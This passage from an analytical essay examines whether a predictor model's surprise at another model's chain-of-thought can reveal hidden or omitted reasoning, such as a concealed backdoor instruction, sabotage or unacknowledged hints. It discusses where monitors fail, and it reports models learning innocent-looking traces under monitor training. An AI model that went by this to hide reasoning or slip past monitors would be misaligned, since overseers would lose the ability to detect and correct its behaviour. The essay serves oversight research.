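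The predictor was QwQ-32B, which never saw the backdoor instruction. The researchers used it to calculate two scores for each trace. The first was the trace's perplexity, which takes a single pass over the text. For the second, QwQ-32B read the trace up to the end of each sentence and predicted the next step, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the prediction captured the core reasoning and intent of the real one. This score was the share of predictions that Claude judged correct. The step-level method takes much more compute, since a trace of 300 sentences needs 300 predictions and 300 judgements.

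### Results

Mean perplexity was 20% higher for traces that openly discussed the backdoor than for honest ones. When Claude removed the passages about the backdoor, mean perplexity fell but stayed above that of the honest traces. But individual traces varied so much that the groups overlapped heavily.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures this overlap. It is the probability that a randomly chosen altered trace gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For traces with the backdoor passages removed, the step-level score had an AUC of 0.925, while perplexity did little better than chance. The step-level score also separated honest traces from randomly cut ones almost perfectly.

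Perplexity may have done badly partly because it averages over the whole trace. One unexplained leap that added 5 nats of surprise to a 4,000-token trace would raise its perplexity by only about 0.1%, while a 20% increase requires about 0.18 extra nats per token. The step-level score is also an average, but it isn't affected by differences in wording that don't change the reasoning.

Showing QwQ-32B the programming problem did not meaningfully change its perplexity, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that traces often restate the problem, so the predictor soon has most of the same information.

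For comparison, the researchers asked a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, whether each trace had skipped any steps. It flagged 13% of intact honest traces, 31% of honest traces with a fifth of their steps removed, and 52% of intact backdoor traces. Removing the backdoor passages changed the last figure by only 2 percentage points. The model's answers apparently depended more on unusual content than on missing steps.

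This comparison gives the step-level method an advantage, because that method used a 32-billion-weight predictor and a much stronger judge. The researchers chose Qwen3-8B for this test because QwQ-32B would have needed too much compute. Asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly whether steps were missing would have shown more clearly whether the predictions themselves added anything.

### Deleted steps and unwritten steps

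Deleting text is a poor imitation of reasoning that a model never wrote down. Claude wrote the rest of each trace with the deleted passages still in context, so the remaining text may refer to a variable or a plan that no longer appears. Even an exact copy of Claude would probably predict the cut trace poorly. If Claude had done the step in its activations, an exact copy would do the same and predict the next sentence as well as usual. The experiment therefore tests whether a predictor can detect deletions, which is probably easier than detecting reasoning that was never written down.

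A commenter on the post by Ivanova and colleagues raised the related objection that a model that deliberately leaves something out of its trace could probably also keep the rest more or less logical. The commenter suggested a more realistic test, using a task that needs some reasoning but is easy enough for the model to do in one pass. The researchers would either choose a subject the model tends to conceal, such as its own bias, or instruct the model to conceal its reasoning.

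*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example of such a trace. Llama-3.1-8B answered an algebra problem wrongly without a hint. When given a hint pointing to the correct option, it wrote a coherent derivation of that option and never mentioned the hint. As in the earlier coin-toss example, each step followed from the one before, so the reasoning had no gap for a predictor to detect.

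They also tested how well gaps in logic indicate unfaithfulness in traces with no steps removed, which human annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. A small language model checked whether each step followed from the question and the earlier steps. The number of unsupported steps predicted the human labels with an AUC of only 0.569, and most of that predictive power came from longer traces having more steps. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.771 on the same traces by reading each one and rating its faithfulness. This is the opposite of what Ivanova and colleagues found, although the checking model was much weaker than QwQ-32B and unfaithful traces don't always have missing steps.

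The backdoor instruction also differs from real hidden reasoning. It told Claude to do something that QwQ-32B had no reason to expect, which could explain much of the 20% rise in perplexity. A model that misbehaved without being told to would have the same prompt as the predictor. Instructions can also leave evidence in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports that monitors did fairly well on seven reasoning models when the prompt told the models to act on a detail and conceal it, because the instructions leaked into the traces.

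Another problem is that Claude wrote the traces, screened them, made the targeted cuts and judged the predictions. If it judged QwQ-32B's steps more harshly in traces that still contained odd remarks about the backdoor, the score would partly reflect those remarks. Scoring the predictions again with another company's model could check for this. In practice, a developer worried about a target model's hidden reasoning also couldn't rely on that model as the judge.

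Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They call random deletion a crude approximation, note that Claude may not have removed every reference to the backdoor, and describe their results as inconclusive. They advise developers not to adopt the methods in their current state. The step-level score achieved perfect separation for the randomly cut backdoor traces, but only at a threshold the researchers chose after seeing the results. The AUC of 0.925 doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working detector would need one.

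### Surprise from honest reasoning

A predictor can also fail on reasoning that has no gaps. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared mathematical solutions written by people and by language models. It measured how predictable each step was to three other models, using a score based on the highest next-token probability, where higher means more predictable. With Qwen3-8B as the predictor, human steps scored 0.110 and model-written steps 0.327. Rewriting the human solutions in a different style lowered their score to 0.060, so unfamiliar phrasing probably wasn't the main cause. A target model that reasons honestly but differently from other models could therefore trigger many false alarms.

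Ordinary changes of direction in the reasoning add more noise, because words such as "wait" are hard for an unrelated model to predict. A developer could reduce this noise by subtracting the target's own surprise at each token. Suppose the target has worked out a sum internally and gives the token "7" a probability of 0.95, while the predictor gives it 0.05. The predictor's surprise is 3.0 nats and the target's is 0.05, a difference of about 2.9. If the target instead writes "Wait", which it gave a probability of 0.3 and the predictor gave 0.1, the predictor's surprise is still 2.3 nats, but the difference is only 1.1.

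Ivanova and colleagues did not test this measure, and their traces with deleted text would be unsuitable for it because the target model would also assign low probability to the text after each deletion. The measure would still raise false alarms whenever the target was better at the problem than the predictor.

### Choosing a predictor

Companies that use speculative decoding already run a small draft model that predicts the target model's text. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the draft model's probabilities could provide the perplexity score with no extra computation. But they warn against using a draft model distilled directly from the target. Such a model may have learned the target's deceptive habits along with its style. It would then assign high probability to deceptive steps, and the score can flag only steps that the draft model would be unlikely to produce itself.

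An unrelated predictor avoids some of this risk, but it will also fail to predict the target's harmless habits. The predictor's ability matters too. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop* describes tests in which models combined two or three facts without writing anything out. If a target skips a step like this, a predictor of similar ability may skip it too and still predict what the target writes next. A weaker predictor is more likely to fail there, but it is also more likely to fail on difficult reasoning that the target has written out in full. Ivanova and colleagues tested only one predictor, so their results don't show which size or degree of relatedness would work best.

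Kokotajlo proposed using the score as a training reward, which carries a different risk. Ivanova and colleagues caution that a model might learn to look as if it were reasoning continuously. Similarly, a model that Baker and colleagues trained against a monitor learned to write innocent-looking traces.

### False alarms when hidden reasoning is rare

Suppose that 1 trace in 1,000 hides reasoning, and that a detector catches 90% of these traces and wrongly flags 5% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged trace really hides reasoning is

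(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

Only about 1.8% of the alarms are correct, much as in the earlier example of a monitor looking for rare violations. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

This example assumes better detection than the experiment achieved on traces without the backdoor passages. If the scores of honest and altered traces followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.925 would correspond to catching about 65% of altered traces at a 5% false-alarm rate. Ivanova and colleagues suggest flagging traces whose perplexity is, for example, three standard deviations from the honest average. Under the same assumption, applying that threshold to the step-level score would reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.14% but catch only 17% of altered traces, and about 11% of alarms would be correct.

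A detector with many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter, and Ivanova and colleagues propose using perplexity this way. In the example, a stronger monitor would have to read about 5% of the traces, including 90% of those that hide reasoning. The filter helps only if the stronger monitor can recognise a step that the text doesn't show.

The developer also needs a reliable baseline. Ivanova and colleagues suggest using traces from an existing trusted model, or the target's own traces in subjects where answers can be checked, but they note that a small change to the prompt or the target's weights could shift average perplexity. A baseline from school mathematics might make every legal analysis look suspicious.

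### Other ways to look for missing reasoning

The predictor experiment appears to have no published replication. Its first author helped devise the tasks in Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues' *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (2026). One task is to detect whether a model reached its answer independently or copied a hint. The researchers tried probes, word-frequency classifiers and GPT-5.2 as a monitor, but they did not try using a predictor's surprise as a signal. For another task, detecting whether a model was about to stop reasoning, they balanced trace lengths so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by measuring length.

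Length caused the same problem for Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*. They compared a model's behavior under a neutral prompt with its behavior when told to reason step by step or to answer directly. Their score combined six measures, including the entropy of the model's predictions. Before they adjusted for output length, the score was high even for single-step arithmetic. Perplexity already adjusts for length, but traces of different lengths may also differ in content, so a predictor test should still compare traces of similar length.

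*Mind the Gap* (2025) trains a model to find and fill "thought leaps", which it defines as pairs of neighbouring steps with a necessary step missing between them. The added steps are meant to improve training data, and even a plausible one wouldn't show what the original model had computed.

A more direct test for unstated shortcuts is TRACE, from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025). Exploiting a loophole is often easier than solving the real task, so a cheating model may need only a small part of its trace to earn the reward. TRACE cuts the trace at several points, makes the model answer from each one, and measures how often the answer passes an automatic check. Early success suggests a shortcut, even if the full trace shows no sign of one. In mathematics, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* reports a gain of more than 65% over the strongest text monitor it tested, which had 72 billion weights.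 But Datta and colleagues found that models often settle on an answer early without cheating, so TRACE could wrongly flag a model that was answering an easy question. TRACE also requires running the target model from a partial trace, which outsiders often can't do.

Deleting steps and checking whether the answer changes is less promising. On the human-labelled traces that Angdembay and colleagues used, this method had an AUC of 0.349, which is worse than chance. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can still reach the answer when a step is missing, while a rationalisation depends more on its exact text.

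None of the text-based methods would work if models stopped reasoning in words. For models whose intermediate steps are lists of numbers instead of text, *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that probing the activations at the answer was the most consistent way to tell whether a model had relied on a hint. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* measures how many consecutive steps an architecture can perform without passing through readable text. That measure can't show whether a particular trace has a gap, but it gives a rough idea of how much reasoning could be missing if there is one.

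## Whether predicting a trace amounts to insight into the reasoning

Ivanova and colleagues used their predictor only to pick out traces that deserve a closer look. A more ambitious hope is that a model able to predict another model's traces has learned how that model reasons, and could pass this knowledge to a monitor. The argument runs as follows:

1. A separate model can predict the target's traces well.
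2. A model that predicts the traces well has modelled the process that writes them.
3. The process that writes the traces also determines the target's behaviour.
4. The predictor therefore gives a monitor insight into the target's reasoning.

Insight here means knowing what leads the target model to its answers, well enough to say what it would do if the circumstances changed. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers who make a claim about oversight mark each link in the argument for it as supported, unsupported or assumed. Most measurements concern only the first link in the argument from predicting a trace to having insight into the reasoning.

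### How well the predictor has to do

The best evidence that prediction works is that Meng found an overlap of about 0.92 between a target model and a draft model from the same family. A larger predictor trained on the target's traces would probably do better. Prediction was weaker on words such as "wait", where the cross-family draft's suggestions were the target's top choice only 37% of the time.

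Better predictors may overcome this weakness, but a high average score can still hide poor predictions on the traces that matter most to a monitor. Suppose a target behaves exactly like an ordinary model except on 1 prompt in 10,000, where it plans to plant a flaw in the code it is writing. The predictor is a copy of the ordinary model, so its average surprisal on normal prompts is 0.3 nats per token, the lowest possible. On the exceptional prompts it is 3 nats. If all traces are equally long, the exceptions raise the overall average from 0.3 to 0.30027 nats and the perplexity by less than 0.03%. The average overlap is still at least 0.9999, even though the predictor does badly on the prompts where the target plans to plant a flaw.

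A test on 1,000 random prompts would include none of the exceptions about 90% of the time. The developer would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Behaviour can also be rare because it depends on an unlikely random draw. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more samples, so a developer could test every prompt once and still miss them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) anticipated some rare failures by estimating how likely each test query was to produce a given behaviour, then extrapolating from the highest of these probabilities to as many as 1,000 times more queries. This method uses the target's own outputs, not a second model's predictions of its text. It also requires the highest probabilities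 to grow predictably with the number of queries, and a target with one isolated trigger might give no such early sign.

### Whether good prediction requires a model of the process

The best argument for inferring insight into the reasoning from accurate prediction rests on a theorem about agents, such as classifiers that predict labels from features, that make a decision in an environment whose variables affect one another. Suppose such an agent chooses optimally in the original environment and also after each of a large set of interventions, meaning outside changes to the variables. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, for almost all such tasks, the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate.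 By analogy, a predictor that stayed accurate through every change to the target model's prompt and internal state would have to contain a causal model of how the target writes.

Tests of trace prediction don't come near meeting this condition, because they leave the target unchanged and use familiar kinds of prompts. Richens and Everitt also note that knowing how often features and labels occur together generally isn't enough to determine which causes which. Likewise, a predictor could model exactly how often each trace accompanies each answer without capturing whether the trace produced the answer or a hidden process produced both.

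Planetary motion is a convenient test case because Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry before Newton explained them by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict gravitational force, which should have been easy for a model that already used Newton's law. Its force predictions were poor, and formulas fitted to them looked nothing like Newton's law and were different for each of five samples of solar systems. The same fitting procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had the true masses, velocities and positions.

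In another test, Vafa and colleagues trained models on the moves of the board game Othello. They later had a model reconstruct the board, and its reconstruction often contained errors but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The model had kept "enough of" the board to predict the next move. A trace predictor may similarly keep only the distinctions that affect the next words. If two states of the target lead to the same text, predicting that text does not require telling them apart.

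This failure can be avoided. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of it to how the original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, which obscured how close positions were to each other. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training sequences so that small errors would not build up. They also varied the length of the model's context. With a long context the model fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, while with a short one it came to represent forces.

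A predictor can therefore learn either the pattern or the cause, depending on its design. The researchers could tell which it had learned because they already knew Newton's law, but nobody has an equivalent law for another network's reasoning.

Even a perfect prediction of a model's trace doesn't establish how the model reached its answer, and better design can't remove this limit. In a thought experiment, two models learned mathematics from the same textbook, and both write its derivation word for word whenever they see one of its problems. One gets its answer by following the derivation. The other remembers the answer printed at the back of the book and writes the derivation anyway. Each can predict the other's trace perfectly, although they reach their answers differently.

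Let A be the hypothesis that a target follows the derivation, and B the hypothesis that it remembers the printed answer. Both give the trace r the same probability for a question q, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged:

P(A | q, r) / P(B | q, r) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose two models write the same derivation for a textbook problem, but one takes its answer from the derivation and the other recalls the answer printed in the book. An investigator could not tell them apart from their derivations, even with a million examples. But if the derivation ends in 6 and the book misprints the answer as 16, both models still write the same derivation, and the one that relies on memory answers 16. The investigator can therefore distinguish the models by their answers to an altered problem, without predicting any traces.

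Real traces are rarely uniform, and some are impossible to predict without working through the problem. A predictor that fills in the product of two four-digit numbers must have multiplied them or memorised the result. If the target model needs its written steps to reach an answer, an accurate predictor probably carries out similar steps. But this mostly shows that the predictor can multiply, as any competent model could. It doesn't show why the target did that calculation or what else influenced its answer.

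Researchers can also mistake a representation of the text for evidence about the process behind it. In a study of code security, Li, Ma and colleagues fed a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model its own earlier analyses and trained probes to detect whether specific reasoning steps were present. The probes had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers that read only the text did about as well. The probes' advantage over these classifiers was no greater on the model's own analyses than on those of a larger DeepSeek model, so the activations may have reflected only what the model was reading.

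An intervention gave better evidence. Removing the direction that one probe had found changed the target model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. That experiment required access to the target model's activations, which a separate trace predictor doesn't have.

### Whether the same process determines behaviour

The case for the third step is that the same weights produce the trace and the answer, and that on hard enough tasks the answer depends on the written steps.

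The phrase "the process that writes the traces" changes meaning between the second and third steps of the argument. A predictor can succeed by modelling only the parts of the target that affect the wording, but the target's behaviour also depends on parts that leave no recognisable mark on the text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced a model, the model did not acknowledge the hint in either the trace or the answer. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* found answers that the model had not yet disclosed in the text. A predictor could get every word of such a trace right without representing the hint or the early answer.

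### Translating knowledge or simulating an observer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, described a version of this problem before reasoning models existed. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show after a sequence of actions, and a planner chooses actions whose predicted video looks good. Some of those videos might look good only because the actions tamper with the cameras. The predictor would have to represent the tampering somehow to predict the video correctly.

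Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" It shares the computation by which the predictor works out what is happening. People train it on cases simple enough for them to know the answers. Two very different reporters could result:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of events into human terms.
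- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

If the human labels are all correct, both reporters give the same answers in training and score equally well. If people make labelling mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces them. When tampering leaves no visible sign, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

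A trace predictor is much closer to the simulator. It has no access to the target's internal computation, so it has nothing to translate and can learn only what the target tends to write. If the target's traces usually present a respectable derivation, the best prediction is another one.

A more favourable comparison is with the part of the guarding system that predicts the video. A trace predictor that could predict even the target's rare departures might have to represent their causes internally. But its output would still be a trace, so an accurate prediction would omit the cause wherever the target's trace does. Someone would have to extract that knowledge from the predictor's activations, and would again need to know whether the tool they had built to do so was a translator or a simulator.

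*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a system closer to a translator than a predictor. It starts as a copy of the target reasoning model and learns to turn that model's possibly encoded traces into readable text. Unlike a separate predictor, it begins with the target's own way of processing those traces. But access to the target's internal state doesn't guarantee a translation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined models that describe a target's activations in words and found that the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge of the world more than the target's.

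### What a predictable trace adds to the prompt

Success at prediction can even count against reading the trace. As before, let X be the prompt, Z the trace and Y the property a monitor is looking for. The information that the trace adds about Y is

I(Y;Z|X) = H(Z|X) − H(Z|X,Y)

where H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about the trace once the prompt is known, and H(Z|X,Y) is what remains once Y is known as well. The last term can't be negative, and a predictor's cross-entropy can't be lower than the true entropy. Therefore

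I(Y;Z|X) ≤ H(Z|X) ≤ cross-entropy of the predictor

with the cross-entropy added up over the whole trace. If the prompt fully determines the trace, H(Z|X) is zero. The trace then adds no information about Y, and by the bound of Anwar and colleagues it can't improve an ideal monitor's accuracy.

The inequality excludes nothing for ordinary traces. A trace of 2,000 tokens with an average surprise of 0.3 nats per token has a total surprise of 600 nats, while the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Average surprise would have to fall below about 0.00035 nats per token for the inequality to exclude anything. A high total also doesn't show that the trace is informative, since all 600 nats could come from choices of wording.

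A predicted trace is less informative than a real one about a particular run. It depends only on the prompt, the predictor and the predictor's random draws, so it contains no information about how that run differed from other runs of the same prompt. Suppose a target cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs of the same prompt, and the cheating is stated in its trace each time. A monitor that reads the real traces can find all 100. A perfect predictor's traces would also describe cheating 10% of the time, but independently of which runs involved cheating. If the monitor paired one predicted trace with each run, it would flag about 100 runs, and the target would have cheated in only about 10 of them.

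All this concerns an ideal monitor with unlimited computing power, which could work out everything the prompt implies. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines every word of the target model's trace, so the trace adds no information for such a monitor. A more realistic monitor, which can't run the target, may still learn a great deal by reading the trace.

Several researchers have tried to define information in a way that accounts for an observer's limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages. In the standard sense, they contain a lot of information about an opponent's plans, but the reader can't use it until someone decrypts them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing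 power. Their examples include AlphaZero, a game-playing system that reached superhuman strength from the rules alone.

A weak monitor could benefit from a forecast that it couldn't have computed itself. For example, the predictor may have learned from thousands of earlier traces that certain kinds of prompts often lead the target model to cheat. How much any reader gains depends on what it can already work out. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues in which the usefulness of traces for predicting whether an answer was correct varied substantially with the reader's strength and whether it could see the prompt.

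### Where forecasts help

Unlike a real trace, a forecast can be available before the target model runs. A developer could use it to send risky prompts to an isolated environment or to withhold an agent's access to important systems. A raised probability that a run will go wrong is enough to justify these precautions, even if the forecast can't identify exactly which runs will.

Predictions can also help a developer notice when the target changes. If the developer trains the target further but keeps the predictor fixed, worse predictions on the same prompts are a sign that the target now writes differently. This might be a harmless change of style, so the developer would still have to investigate.

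The best-tested use is predicting what would happen if the prompt were different. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether predictors could tell effective prompt edits, which changed a behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, from ineffective ones, which changed it by at most 15. Predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did no better with any of three tools for reading the target's activations than with the text alone. The tools' descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. One tool's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the effective edits.

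These forecasts are closer to insight than trace prediction is, because experiments can show whether they are right. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the target could run the edited prompt instead. Forecasts are most useful when running it would be expensive or dangerous. When the researchers applied their method to reasoning models, they also found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with the chain of thought visible.

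### Innocent answers and innocent reconstructions

Advance warning does not help an outsider who receives a finished answer and wants to know what reasoning produced it. Trace inversion can produce a plausible trace, but it is least useful when the target model has hidden its misbehaviour well.

Suppose a target model sabotages its work in 100 of 10,000 runs, and 80 of the sabotaged answers look exactly like honest ones. Together with the 9,900 honest answers, that makes 9,980 innocent-looking answers, of which about 0.8% come from sabotaged runs. A perfect reconstruction model would therefore write an incriminating trace for about 0.8% of these answers. Because it couldn't tell the sabotaged answers from the honest ones, it would on average incriminate fewer than one of the 80 sabotaged runs and about 79 of the honest ones. A model trained only on honest traces would incriminate none of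 them.

The real trace may contain evidence that the answer lacks. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a monitor that read only the answer would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the trace acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint. A reconstruction can't recover that evidence if nothing in the answer points to it.

Specific detail makes a reconstruction look more informative than it is. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar problem with rewarding reporters for varied answers. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one possible world that fits the observations. Its answers would vary from case to case without revealing the predictor's latent knowledge. A reconstruction model does much the same when it picks one possible line of reasoning that fits the answer.

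### Evidence that would count for more

Correctly forecasting the effects of interventions would be much stronger evidence that a predictor has insight into the target's reasoning. Researchers could change the printed answer in the textbook example, remove a fact from a prompt or alter the target's activations, and record the forecast before running the target. They should compare it with the forecast of a predictor given information only about how ordinary models behave, to separate general knowledge from knowledge of this target. They also need to vary the interventions. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which a method gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions.

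Rare cases need a separate score. In the earlier example, a test on 50 of the exceptional prompts would show that the predictor fails on them, despite its average overlap of 0.9999. Such cases are hard to find because the developer may not know what triggers them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* combines methods for steering a model's behaviour with statistical techniques for rare events to estimate small probabilities without drawing tens of thousands of samples. Similar methods might help build a test set of rare cases.

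Predicting the influence of facts that the trace omits would be even harder. In the thyroid experiments by Bürger and colleagues, for example, a predictor would have to predict whether the patient's sex had influenced a diagnosis when the trace never used it. Researchers could check its predictions by removing that fact and sampling again. A predictor that succeeded on new cases would provide information that a reader could not get from the trace alone, though it might have learned only that this target tends to rely on such facts, not how.

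Any of these tests should include a simple rule for comparison. Li, Ma and colleagues found that a monitor could tell whether a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. In their security study, a jury of three OpenAI models judged the DeepSeek model's analyses using the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer. The jury's overall verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have matched 53%.
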